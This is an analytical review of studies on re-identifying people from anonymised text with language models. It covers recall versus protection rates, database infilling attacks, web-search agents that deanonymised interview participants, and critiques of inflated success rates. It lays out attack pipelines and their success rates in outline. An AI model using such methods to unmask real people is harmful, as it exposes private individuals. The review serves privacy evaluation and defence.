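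1 − (1 − 0.33)^5 ≈ 0.86.

The measured rate was 94%. GPT-4.1 missed only 1% of single identifiers, but if its misses were independent, it would miss at least one in about 18% of texts containing 20 identifiers. A low error rate per identifier is therefore weak evidence that a long medical record is protected.

### Clues that are only implied

The 32% starting rate for implicit texts mostly reflects the attacker's limits, so it is weak evidence that these texts are safe. GPT-4.1 often fails to infer enough of the five attributes even from the original texts, which have no direct identifier to make up for that. A better attacker would have a higher starting rate.

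Anonymisation then reduces the attacker's success rate only from 32% to 28% on average. The tools look for words that state a fact, but these texts spread the fact across a sentence or a whole conversation. In one text, a speaker says that children in "our district" visited the Tech Museum in San Jose, and GPT-4.1 left the museum and the city in place. In another, a widow mentions her husband's death, and Llama 3.1 masked "husband" but left "passed away two winters ago" and "now it's just me".

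Telling a tool what to look for helps much less when details are implied than when they are explicit. When Krčo and colleagues added all 15 identifiers to GPT-4.1's instructions, the re-identification rate on a sample of 50 texts fell from 30% to 14% at the easy level, but only from 18% to 16% at the implicit level. The rate fell to 1% when a model replaced the entire text with a summary of at most two sentences.

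Small differences between tools at this level mean little. The attacker re-identified 37% of people after one NER tool, UniNER, had masked the documents, compared with 32% from the originals. Masking doesn't normally give a reader new information, so this five-point gap may well be chance.

The results for implicit clues were different in the Malaysian version of the benchmark. Chew and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 both to write the texts and to attack them. Before anonymisation, the model could re-identify only 5% of people from the first batch of implicit texts in Malaysian English. The researchers then strengthened the clues in 61 of the 100 texts by hand, which raised the rate to 35%. The rate before anonymisation therefore depends heavily on how strong the clues are.

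Several tools cut the rate from that 35% to almost zero. It fell to 2% with Presidio and to 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 under a more detailed prompt, but was still 25% with UniNER. This may be because the strengthened clues relied more on the names of local places and institutions, which an NER tool can find. The finding that anonymisation barely helps against implied details comes from one set of American texts and may not hold for others.

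### Why recall can be high while risk stays high

Developers usually judge an anonymisation tool by its *recall*, the share of the entities listed by annotators that the tool hides. Recall is a poor measure of privacy because it gives every entity the same weight and ignores anything the annotators didn't list.

The nurse from the earlier example shows the problem with equal weights. Suppose the list has three items: she is a nurse, she works nights and she has adopted twins. A tool that hides the first two has a recall of 67% and leaves 200 people who fit the remaining details. A tool that hides only the adoption has a recall of 33% but leaves 400, so it protects her better despite its lower recall.

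Recall also doesn't account for two clues that reveal the same thing. Staab and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. Hiding either statement gives a recall of one half, but a reader can still work out the writer's age from the other.

Oh and colleagues built a benchmark, SPIA, to measure this gap. It contains 675 English documents, of which 144 are judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 are synthetic online texts. Annotators recorded what a reader could infer about every person in a document, including lawyers, judges and relatives, rather than only marking words to hide. They recorded 7,040 facts about 1,712 people, in 15 categories including passport number, sex, nationality and education.

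For the main test, Oh and colleagues anonymised the judgments and 151 of the online texts, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify each person and infer the same kinds of fact. A correct answer scores 1, and a vaguer one, such as "California" for Los Angeles, scores 0.5. The protection rate is

1 − (points the attacker scores) / (facts inferable from the original).

If a document originally revealed nine facts and the attacker scores 3.5 points on the anonymised version, the protection rate is 1 − 3.5/9, or 61%. Oh and colleagues left out facts that the annotators had been unsure about.

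The next table compares three tools on the court judgments. Longformer is an NER model trained on other judgments from the same court. The other two are general language models instructed to redact eight categories of information, including job titles and education.

| Tool | Recall (share of listed words hidden) | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 94.0% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% | 39.6% |
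| GPT-4.1 | 99.0% | 67.4% |

In the judgments, Longformer completely hid 99.7% of the direct identifiers, yet two-thirds of the facts could still be inferred. Llama hid fewer of the listed words than Longformer but protected more facts. GPT-4.1's protection rate was twice Longformer's, although its recall was only five points higher. On the online texts, Longformer's recall was lower, at 88.3%, but its protection rate rose to 59.7%. Length probably explains much of this rise, since the online texts averaged 260 characters and gave the attacker far less context than the judgments, which averaged 3,918.

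Readers can still infer so much from the judgments partly because role descriptions remain. A tool may mask "lawyer" but keep "representing the applicant", from which a reader can infer the profession. Since lawyers generally need a law degree, the reader can also infer the person's education, which SPIA counts as another exposed fact.

This example also shows why a protection rate of 33% is less alarming than it sounds. SPIA gives a lawyer's degree the same weight as an applicant's name, and only 366 of the 3,350 facts in the judgments are names. Knowing a judge's occupation, or that someone's lawyer went to university, does almost nothing to identify them. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting ignores differences in risk and the effect of combining facts. Their results are strong evidence that high recall doesn't prevent attribute inference, but they don't show how many of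 these people a reader could identify. RAT-Bench comes closer to measuring that because it weighs details by how rare they are together, but it uses invented conversations and deliberately unusual people.

### How much depends on the attacking model

Tests with weaker models underestimate the risk. Staab and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with other models as attackers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B inferred clearly less than GPT-4, while Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B produced similar results to GPT-4 in most rounds. Krčo and colleagues used the later GPT-4.1. They also tried GPT-5, but it often refused to guess personal attributes. Such refusals don't protect against a reader who can switch to a model that refuses less often.

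Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main attacker in both SPIA and the Malaysian benchmark, dates from September 2025. Stronger models have since appeared and might infer more from the same texts.

The ranking of tools may be more stable than the rates. Oh and colleagues repeated their evaluation with GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as attackers, and the tools ranked in almost the same order each time, with rank correlations of about 0.98. Duong and colleagues found more variation when they compared pairs of anonymised versions of the same documents. Using a different family of attacking model changed the result in 124 of 504 comparisons. In 119 of these, a statistically clear difference appeared or disappeared, and in the other five, the opposite version was rated more private.

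An attacker can also fail when the information is still in the text. Duong and colleagues replaced the words that revealed a patient's sex with their opposites, so that "she" became "he" and "husband" became "wife". GPT-4o-mini then guessed the wrong sex for 74% of the people, and by the usual measure of attack accuracy the altered text looked more private than redacted text. When the researchers told the model about the swap and gave it the same text again, the average probability it assigned to the correct sex rose from 25% to 77%.

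## What changes when the reader can consult other documents?

Suppose a local newspaper ran the headline "Swan crashes through workshop roof in Hexham" but didn't name the workshop's owner. Nora's masked message hides the town and the date, but a reader who searches for the swan finds the article, which gives both. A search for organ tuners in Hexham then brings up a business page with Nora's name and phone number. Neither page links Nora to the swan, but together they fill in four of the five labels in the message. The fifth, Paris, stays hidden because nobody published anything about her trip.

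A reader can use a remaining clue to find a document, infer a likely value for a masked entity from it, and use that value to narrow the next search. Searching for "organ tuner" would bring up businesses all over the country, but adding "in Hexham" narrows the results to one. Mistakes also carry forward. If the first search had turned up a different swan in Kendal, the reader would have looked for an organ tuner there, and might have found one.

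Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, observed this narrowing in real ChatGPT conversations. They masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 conversations, then gave the masked text to a language model with web search. A rough location and an affiliation narrowed the search to a broad group of people, the user's role and research topic narrowed it to one field, and details about publications left a few candidates. The model then identified one person by comparing events mentioned in the chats with public career histories. The conversations came from a group of at most 12 possible users, so the researchers could confirm that the model had correctly named a member. In most of the other conversations, the model could only partly narrow the search.

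### Filling in the blanks from a database

In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) automated this loop to measure how much it recovers with different amounts of background knowledge. Their program picks the 100 documents in a database that best match the masked text. For each mask, it finds the passages in those documents that seem most likely to contain the missing words and gives them to a language model with the text around the mask. The model guesses the missing words, the program writes the guess into the document, and the process repeats until no masks remain.

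The test documents were 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 298 synthetic clinical notes about 85 invented patients. A named-entity recognition model masked the biographies and notes. Human annotators had masked the names in the judgments, along with indirect identifiers such as job titles.

For the biographies, the general background was the rest of Wikipedia, about 4.7 million articles. For the judgments, it was 28,569 legal summaries, reports and notices of pending cases, plus three articles about each case that a language model had written from the original ruling. For the clinical notes, it was 1,146 patient records, including those of the 85 patients. The table shows the percentage of masked entities that a small model trained for the task recovered word for word.

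| Documents available to the reader | Biographies | Judgments | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.8 | 18.3 |
| General background | 7.6 | 11.3 | 18.9 |
| Also the originals of other documents in the collection | 9.6 | 14.3 | 42.3 |
| Also the original of the masked document | 80.1 | 66.0 | 90.9 |

The reader in the last row is unusual in already having the unmasked document and only needing to find it. The strictest interpretation of the GDPR assumes this kind of reader. The paper's headline figure, that an attacker can recover as many as 80% of masked passages, comes from this row. Without the original, the program recovered less than 15% of the entities in the biographies and judgments.

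Charpentier and Lison's results don't support their further conclusion that even modest background knowledge is enough to recover most indirect identifiers. With general background, the small model recovered 12% of the indirect identifiers in the judgments exactly. A larger general-purpose model reached 48% on a looser measure that gives credit for partly correct guesses. But with no documents, that model still scored 37% on dates by this measure while getting almost none exactly right, so much of the credit is probably for fragments of dates.

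The gain from general background was clearest for the judgments, but much of it may come from the articles written from the original rulings. These articles stand in for press coverage, so the result shows what a reader can recover when someone has written about the same case. For the clinical notes, the patients' own records made almost no difference, perhaps because the program handled their format poorly. Other notes helped much more, raising the recovery of place names from under 1% to 63%. Many patients had several notes, so an unmasked note could presumably supply a town missing from another.

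Details that recur across documents are easier to recover than details unique to one person. In one case against Poland, the program used other judgments to fill in the correct name of the government's representative, but gave the applicant someone else's name. Across all the judgments, it recovered under 1% of direct identifiers unless the database contained the original.

In all three collections, more than half of the masked words appeared somewhere in the 100 documents retrieved from general background, so finding relevant documents wasn't the main obstacle. The program often failed to pick out the relevant passage. Some of the matches were accidental, though, since a masked word like "four" appears in almost any long document.

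Charpentier and Lison then tested whether filling in the blanks helps to identify the person. They gave a separate model each filled-in document and a list of names, 127 for the judgments and 85 for the clinical notes. They then counted how often the right name was among the model's first ten choices. Random guessing would succeed 8% of the time for the judgments and 12% for the clinical notes.

| Version of the document | Judgments | Clinical notes |
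|---|---|---|
| Masked | 28% | 57% |
| Filled in using general background | 31% | 62% |
| Filled in with the original available | 61% | 99% |

Recovering a tenth of the masked entities in the judgments therefore added only about three percentage points to the chance of finding the right name. Most of the advantage over guessing came from text the annotators had left unmasked. Charpentier and Lison acknowledge that the high rates for clinical notes may partly reflect patterns in the synthetic text.

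### Does it matter which blank comes first?

Each guess becomes part of the model's next input, so a correct early guess could help with later masks and a wrong one could mislead. Charpentier and Lison's follow-up, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), tested this on the same 127 judgments with a different language model. It compared four orders for guessing the masks: top to bottom, bottom to top, random, and starting where the model's confidence was highest.

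The order of filling the masks made little difference with general background, where exact recovery ranged from 10.5% to 12.1% and starting with the masks the model was most certain about worked best. With the original judgments available, the range was wider, from 36.8% to 44.7%, and filling the masks from top to bottom worked best. These figures come from single runs, so small differences may be chance. The program also measured the model's certainty only once, at the start, so an order that changed as the masks were filled might do better.

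Pooling the guesses helped more consistently. The program repeated the process in several orders, added up the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, and chose the answer with the highest total for each mask. The researchers also tried a version of the model that reasons before answering, which took about 25 times as long.

| Method | General background | Originals available |
|---|---|---|
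| Best single order | 12.1% | 44.7% |
| Pooled guesses | 14.5% | 48.7% |
| Reasoning, best single order | 14.5% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning, pooled guesses | 15.3% | 57.2% |

Access to the originals adds more than 30 points whichever method the reader uses. Reasoning and pooling together add about three points with general background and 12 with the originals, so a more capable reader gains most when it can consult the relevant document.

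### Agents that search the web

In these experiments, the researchers chose which documents the reader could consult. An *agent*, a language model that can use tools and decide its own next step, can search the public web instead. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after redacting some identifying details. The interviewees included 125 scientists, many of whom described their research at length.

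In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 interviews in which a scientist discussed published work and had an agent search for the publications. The agent gave seven matches its highest confidence rating. Li checked the methods, findings and timelines by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

Finding the publication doesn't always identify the interviewee. Some of the six matches involved a thesis, which has a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Ko and colleagues also confirmed six identifications among the scientists, though they couldn't tell whether these were the same six people. In one case, their agent found a public profile that described the interviewee's approach to research in nearly the same words, a match that masking named entities wouldn't have prevented.

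Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Whatever the company intended, the identifications are evidence about what identifying details redaction leaves in a transcript.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran an agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and on profiles from two forums, Hacker News and Reddit. The table gives the agent's *precision*, the share of its answers that were right, and its *recall*, the share of all people tested that it correctly identified. This recall differs from the one used to score anonymisation tools, which measures how many entities they hide.

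| Texts | People tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News profiles | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit profiles of academics | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit profiles from career discussions | 36 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic interviews with scientists | 33 | 27% | 82% |

The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. The researchers had no list of the interview participants, so the interview figures depend on their judgement of which matches were right. They knew who the forum users were, because they had chosen users who revealed their identities and had then removed the identifying details from the profiles. People who link their accounts to their real names may write more freely about themselves, so the forum rates probably overstate the risk to someone who tries to stay anonymous.

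Lermen and colleagues removed names, usernames and personal web addresses from the forum profiles, but kept universities, places, local businesses and the names of users' colleagues, many of which an NER tool would mask. The results therefore show how well a pseudonym protects someone whose text still contains named entities, not how well removing those entities would.

The same is true of their larger tests, which replaced web search with a fixed pool of candidates. In one, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When the method was set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found the right account for 45% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older technique that doesn't use language models. The task became only gradually harder as the pool grew. With 90% of matches correct, the share of profiles matched to the right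 account fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

Another test shows that small details make people easier to identify as they accumulate. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a general film forum and those from several specialist ones, then tried to match the two halves using what each user had written about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. But film titles are named entities, so a tool that masked them would remove much of this evidence.

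### Web search after entity masking

The interviews are more relevant to the question, but Anthropic's redaction wasn't a standard entity-masking procedure, and outside researchers can't be sure who the participants were. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) addressed both problems with 822 synthetic interviews about real people. Wen and Li chose people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names and collected details from web pages those people had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview for each person, describing employers and publications indirectly. Reviewers redacted any remaining direct identifiers, and the researchers blocked the original Reddit discussions from the search results.

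The five most successful agents correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, named at most 28% without web search, which suggests that memorised information explains only part of their success.

Here, the interviews were protected in large part because the remaining clues often didn't lead the agents to the right page. Once a person's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified that person 91% of the time, but even the agent with the best searches retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews.

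Wen and Li used Presidio to mask the named entities in 143 interviews, selected because at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified the person. Masking reduced average accuracy from 75% to 62%, but at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the interviews, all but 21. The remaining clues were often ordinary descriptions, such as a role mentioned with a project and a time period.

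This is the most direct evidence that web search can defeat entity masking, but it doesn't measure the full effect of removing entities. Reviewers had already redacted the interviews, so Presidio had little left to mask and changed only 0.42% of the characters. It would probably have reduced accuracy more on untouched text. The 85% also applies only to interviews that the models could identify beforehand. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), a study of a defence called AURA, used a similar selection of 53 real Anthropic interviews. Agents still identified between 26 and 40 of them after Presidio.

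Identification is much rarer when nobody selects the interviews in advance. Wen and Li also searched for the participants in all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that were consistent across repeated runs. Without a list of participants, they couldn't confirm these matches or count the people they had missed. The 3.4% is still a useful reason not to apply the 85% to interviews in general, because most people don't have a detailed public record that matches what they say in an interview.

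The amount of public information about people in a profession probably matters too. In the synthetic interviews, an average of 51% of professors were identified confidently and correctly, but only 6% of actors were. Wen and Li attribute the difference to public records, since a professor's university, research area and publications are easy to search and together point to one person, while a large cast shares a film credit. But the actors' interviews mentioned only a quarter of the details collected about them, compared with 44% for journalists, so some of the gap may be due to how much each interview revealed.

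### How a safe document becomes identifiable

A publisher controls what a document contains but not what other people publish about the same events. In the notation of Staddon and colleagues, C stays the same while R grows. If the Hexham newspaper puts its archive online two years after the release of Nora's masked message, a stranger may be able to identify her from the unchanged message for the first time.

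In Li's seventh match, the scientist's main project appeared to be still under review, so there was no publication to find. The agent found earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors, with similar methods and aims. Li didn't count this as a success, but expects identification to be easier once the paper appears.

New tools can also be used on old documents, so a text can still be identifying long after its release. In 2006, AOL released its users' search histories without their names. About two decades later, Ko and colleagues gave 40 of them to an agent with web search and confirmed the identities of ten people. They had excluded histories in which users identified themselves, but chose ones that returned repeatedly to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, so the result doesn't give the rate for AOL users in general. The study also didn't test entity masking, because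 place names remained in the histories.

The choice of attacking model also matters when the model can search the web. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews masked with Presidio, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 27% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 69% with reasoning turned off and 79% with reasoning at its highest setting. The models may also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of 15 months of progress.

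The risk doesn't rise for every document. Web pages disappear, and a description of someone's job may be harder to match after she changes careers. But archives and private copies limit this protection, and a publisher can't count on it.

An assessment of a document's anonymity made on the day of release can go out of date. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, under the ICO's guidance, organisations that rely on data being anonymous should review that judgement periodically, taking account of new technology and newly public datasets. After a review, an organisation can stop sharing a document, but it can't recover copies that other people have already downloaded.

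## Are the reported success rates inflated?

A language model that saw a court ruling in training may fill in the names in a masked copy from memorised text rather than by inference. Ochs and Habernal argue that flaws of this kind affect the published attacks on text after entity removal, so the reported success rates make entity removal look weaker than it is. They still think it offers no formal guarantee and could well fail against a strong model, but they argue that the experiments haven't shown this because the attacker usually had access to the answer.

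### When newspapers have covered the case

One of the attacks they criticise is in *Anonymity at Risk?*, where Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) first gave language models 7,673 masked rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court and asked them to identify who had been masked. Two small models trained on legal text re-identified a single entity, and the others re-identified none. GPT-4, which saw only 50 of the rulings, kept answering that the person was not in the text.

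The researchers then looked for rulings that the press had covered. Law students helped them find seven whose parties a reader could identify by combining several articles. They collected about 700 related articles and mixed in 1,000 random ones. GPT-3.5 summarised each ruling, a search program picked the five passages that best matched the summary, and GPT-4 tried to name the party from these. It succeeded for five of the seven rulings, though it gave the full name only once, and no model named anyone without the articles.

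A ruling may contain medical or family details that the newspapers left out, and those details attach to a named person only when someone connects the two documents. Ochs and Habernal therefore go too far when they object that the names were already in the newspapers and so were no longer private. Real attackers can read newspapers, as the ICO's motivated intruder would. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that over one decade in Switzerland there were at least 18 requests for name changes after people re-identified convicts. They blame this problem on careless media coverage.

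A better objection is that the search was too easy. The researchers gathered the 700 articles partly by searching for the parties' names, which an attacker wouldn't know, and these articles made up about 40% of the collection. The result of five out of seven therefore shows that GPT-4 could connect a ruling to its press coverage when that coverage had already been supplied. Nyffenegger and colleagues don't present it as an estimate of how many rulings are at risk, and they conclude that large-scale re-identification of rulings was not yet feasible without considerable resources.

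### When the subject is famous

Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) tried to identify celebrities from biographies that people had rewritten from Wikipedia and a tool called Textwash had masked. According to Ochs and Habernal, GPT-3 recognised 59% of the celebrities, and 50% when false details replaced the type labels. But GPT-3 had trained on Wikipedia, and Ochs and Habernal got ChatGPT to name Emma Watson using only a few keywords from one masked biography.

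They also noticed that the same biography fits both Emma Watson and Angelina Jolie. Both are actresses known for a film franchise, and the masked text would be identical for either. A model that answers "Emma Watson" scores a success if the benchmark contains Watson and a failure if it contains Jolie, although the tool has protected both equally well. The score therefore depends partly on whether the benchmark's celebrities are the ones a model names first.

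The models seem to recognise people mostly from facts about them, without needing the exact wording from training. Nyffenegger and colleagues masked the subject's name in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, showed models the first 1,000 characters of each and allowed five guesses. GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of the people, by a lenient measure that would accept "Max Orwell" for George Orwell. For five weaker models, the average fell only from 35% to 33% when a program had paraphrased the text.

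A model reading about a celebrity is therefore like Nora's neighbour, who already knows the organ tuner and needs only a hint. The 59% success rate is some evidence about readers like her, but it is almost certainly too high for a stranger reading about a private person, because few private people have had so much written about them.

### When the model has trained on the originals

Lukas and colleagues (2023) gave their attacker a much greater advantage. According to Ochs and Habernal, the team trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on the original text of Enron e-mails, health reviews and European Court of Human Rights cases. They then masked the same documents with Presidio and had the models fill in the blanks. The models recovered up to 15% of people's names in the e-mails and up to 18% in the court cases.

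Lukas and colleagues also ran a control that most such studies lack, in which they trained models on the masked documents instead of the originals. These models recovered nothing, so all of the measured success came from memorising the originals, and the corrected success rate for this attack is zero. GPT-2 is a weak model, however, so this result doesn't show that later models would also fail. The experiment does show a real danger for an organisation that trains a model on its unmasked files and then releases both the model and the masked copies. Training with *differential privacy*, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one example, reduced the recovery of names to below 1%.

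Memorisation probably also explains how a model built by Morris and colleagues (2022) recognised some people from Wikipedia biographies with 95% of the words masked, since it had trained on Wikipedia and then on those same biographies. Ochs and Habernal raise the same concern about Charpentier and Lison's court judgments, but memorisation can't matter much there, because the small model in Charpentier and Lison's program recovered almost nothing without documents to consult.

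### A test on documents the model had probably never seen

Ochs and Habernal then ran their own attack. They used 28 Czech court announcements from October 2018. The courts had posted these online at addresses they remove within 30 days, but the files had stayed on the server, apparently by mistake. They also used transcripts of 41 travel videos with fewer than 100 views each. The videos appeared on YouTube just after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the model used as the attacker, so it can't have trained on them.

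They translated the announcements into English, then masked both collections with Presidio and a separate NER model. For each document, gpt-oss-120b listed the remaining clues and made three guesses at every masked entity, without web search. A guess counted only if it matched the original words exactly.

| Type of entity | Videos: number masked | Videos: recovered | Announcements: number masked | Announcements: recovered |
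|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 747 | 19.4% | 294 | 11.9% |
| Organisations | 151 | 13.9% | 190 | 3.7% |
| People | 110 | 15.5% | 243 | 0.8% |
| Nationalities, religions, political groups | 102 | 29.4% | 2 | 0% |
| All types, including dates and numbers | 1,120 | 19.1% | 805 | 5.5% |

The success rates are averages, and results varied widely between documents. The model recovered no masked entities from 11 of the announcements and 10 of the videos, but it recovered about half of those in the worst-affected video.

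The figures for people are the most informative, and they suggest that a model that has only the masked text can hardly ever reconstruct a private person's name. In the announcements, the model recovered two of the 243 names (0.8%). Ochs and Habernal trace both to a sentence certifying a true copy, which appeared three times in one document. Presidio had masked the name twice and missed it the third time, so the model only had to copy it. In the videos, most of the recovered names belonged to public or religious figures, such as Buddha and Monty Python, and the model never recovered the name of a video's creator from their introduction.

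The model did better with places. In one transcript, the software masked the name of a city a family visits but left in an "I Love NY gift shop" and a description of giant billboards and crowds. The model worked out New York and Times Square, then used them to guess what other masks hid. Ochs and Habernal conclude that incomplete detection is a key reason for the recoveries and recommend that a person check the software's output. A careful checker would catch "NY", but one looking only for named entities would leave in the description of the billboards, which contains none.

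Missed entities are common in real records too. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested software on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Stanford's TiDE, run without the list of patient details it normally uses, hid 75.9% of the identifiers that human annotators had marked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hid 96.0% but often missed local terms such as "TCH", the hospital's abbreviation. The annotators had missed some of these terms too, and the language models hid 414 identifiers that nobody had marked. An expert reviewed 49 instances, all from the notes with the most disagreement, and confirmed every one.

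If an attack succeeds because the software missed some entities, its success rate overstates the risk that would remain after complete removal, but not the risk in the documents people actually release, which real software has processed.

### What exact matching gets wrong

The New York transcript has 17 masks, and the model guessed five of them exactly. Two more guesses were right in substance, but the scoring rejected "New York City" for "New York" and "M&M's World" for "M&M's". Accepting both would raise the recovery rate for this document from 29% to 41%.

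The same transcript also shows how exact matching can exaggerate success. Three of the five matches are "New York", so the score counts one inference three times. None of the matches is the name of a family member. Common answers are also easy to guess by luck, especially with three attempts. For masked Czech names, the model produced stock guesses such as "Jan Novák". No one in the announcements had that name, but if someone had, the guess would have counted as a recovery, even though such a common name makes a person harder to single out.

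Ochs and Habernal discount even the correct guesses about places, because the model's training data included other texts about Times Square. This confuses general knowledge with memory of the document itself. If the original transcript was in the training data, the model could recall where this family went, and testing it would show nothing about masking. But if the training data only described what Times Square looks like, the model would have to infer where they went, as almost any reader could. Every inference from a clue uses something learned elsewhere, so discounting attacks that rely on general knowledge would rule out all such inferences.

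### Right answers that are only guesses

An attacker can also be right without having learned anything from the document. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates this from real leakage with a formula:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + guessing.

The *leakage rate* is the share of questions whose answers the text states or implies. *Reading accuracy* is the share of those questions that the attacker gets right. The last term is lucky guesses on the other questions, as a share of all questions.

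Suppose an attacker answers 100 questions about the people in some documents, once before masking and once after. When the text supports an answer, the attacker is right 80% of the time. Otherwise it gives the most common answer, which is right 40% of the time.

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the text can answer | 30 | 10 |
| Of these, answered correctly | 24 | 8 |
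| Other questions guessed correctly | 28 | 36 |
| Total correct | 52 | 44 |

Masking removed two-thirds of the leakage, but the attacker's score fell by only eight points. Guessing inflates the score both before and after masking, which makes the protection look much weaker than it is.

Subtracting the score of someone who guesses without reading the documents overcorrects the success rate, because some of the correct guesses are about facts that the text does reveal. Before masking, the attacker answered 52 of the 100 questions correctly, including 24 whose answers it had read in the text. The guesser would get 40 right, so the subtraction would leave only 12.

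The effect could be large in published results. In the test by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 86.7% before masking to 66.3% after. The annotators had inferred all the attributes from the original comments, so the leakage rate before masking was close to 1 and the 86.7% was mostly reading accuracy. If GPT-4 guessed correctly 40% of the time once the clues were gone (an invented figure), then 0.663 = 0.867L + 0.4(1 − L). The leakage rate L would be 0.56, and masking would have removed the support for 44% of the attributes.

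Al Ameen measured how often guessing alone gives the right answer, using unmasked public records of invented firms and people. Always giving the most common answer was right for 479 of 1,842 answers about 16 firms (26%) and 798 of 1,515 answers about 16 people (53%). Al Ameen's own program got 512 answers about the firms right, and it had labelled 465 of these as guesses. Most of those guesses were a correct "no" to questions such as whether an acquisition was pending, which firms seldom answer in public when nothing is happening.

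Asking a language model to quote its evidence can help show whether it guessed. When judges checked the correct answers that came with genuine quotations, the quoted text established the answer in 35 of 54 cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and in only 3 of 98 for Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing therefore inflates some models' scores much more than others'. These rates don't carry over to masked documents, but they are a good reason to distrust any attribute-inference score reported without a guessing baseline. Al Ameen could only put limits on the leakage rate because nobody had checked which answers the records supported.

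### Invented people and private records

Using invented people can rule out memory, but Ochs and Habernal warn that synthetic text has biases of its own. If the model that wrote a document and the model attacking it both tend to choose "James Smith", the attacker will recover the name without any clue. Synthetic text may also lack the connections between facts that real writing contains, which would make attacks look weaker than they are. RAT-Bench took its indirect identifiers from census records, so a shared tendency to choose certain names can't explain its results for those identifiers. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the texts and attacked them, and may have found its own hints unusually easy to interpret.

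Ochs and Habernal believe that only private records can settle whether the reported success rates are inflated, and that public researchers can't get them. They asked their university's ethics board for permission to test an attack on leaked data. The board refused, because using the data would be illegal for a public institution and the attack could expose people in documents already released. It suggested synthetic data instead.

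Hospitals can run such tests on their own records. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone in New York. The attack had four steps:

1. Remove the identifiers with Philter, a standard program for medical notes.
2. Train a language model on the notes of 80% of the patients to predict six facts: sex, borough, year and month of the note, type of insurance, and whether the patient's area is richer or poorer than the median.
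3. Predict the same facts for patients whose notes the model hasn't seen.
4. Find everyone in a patient database who matches the predictions, and pick one at random.

The language model was BERT, a small model from 2018 trained only on general text, so it can't have memorised the notes. At best, the attack picked the right patient 0.34% of the time, about once in 300 attempts. Guessing the most common value for each fact succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, about once in 11,000. With the notes, the attacker therefore succeeded about 37 times as often as by guessing, which is good evidence that identifying information survives in real records after de-identification.

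The absolute rate is less informative. The six facts have only 5,760 possible combinations, or about 30 patients for each, so even an attacker who predicted all six correctly would usually be left with several matching patients. Someone who searched for a rare illness or an unusual job might do much better. But this attacker had a complete patient database and many notes labelled with the right answers, which few outsiders would have. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to 278 million urban Americans and warn of more than 800,000 exposures, but the rate would fall in a larger population because more people would match each prediction.

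The borough predictions are more informative. The study scores them on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect predictions get 100. The model scored 82.8 on the original notes and 78.4 after de-identification, so it kept about 86% of its advantage over guessing. It scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, which suggests that medical content contributes to the remaining advantage, though some of it may come from identifiers that Philter missed.

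Hospitals have also tested human readers on a method known as *hiding in plain sight*, in which software replaces each identifier it finds with a realistic invented one so that any real one it misses doesn't stand out. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* cites a finding that about 70% of identifiers escape human readers. Four people had tried to spot the real identifiers left in notes treated this way. The two who worked at the institution found 32% of them and the two outsiders found 22%, and most of what the readers flagged wasn't a real identifier.

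This test measures whether readers can find what the software missed, but not what they could infer from the rest of the text. It suggests that a missed name does less harm among invented names than among type labels, where it is obvious. The protection is weaker if the software always gives a person the same invented name. In the Czech announcement, two copies of the certifying sentence would then have shown one name and the third another, which would have pointed a reader to the real one.

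Outsiders can't check most in-house results. Jiang and colleagues published their code but can't share the notes. Another hospital could therefore repeat the attack on its own records, but nobody could reproduce these exact figures. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reviews the UK's secure data environments, where researchers work with health records under additional protections. Letting independent teams run attacks inside these environments would partly address the problem that Ochs and Habernal describe.

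### How far the estimates fall

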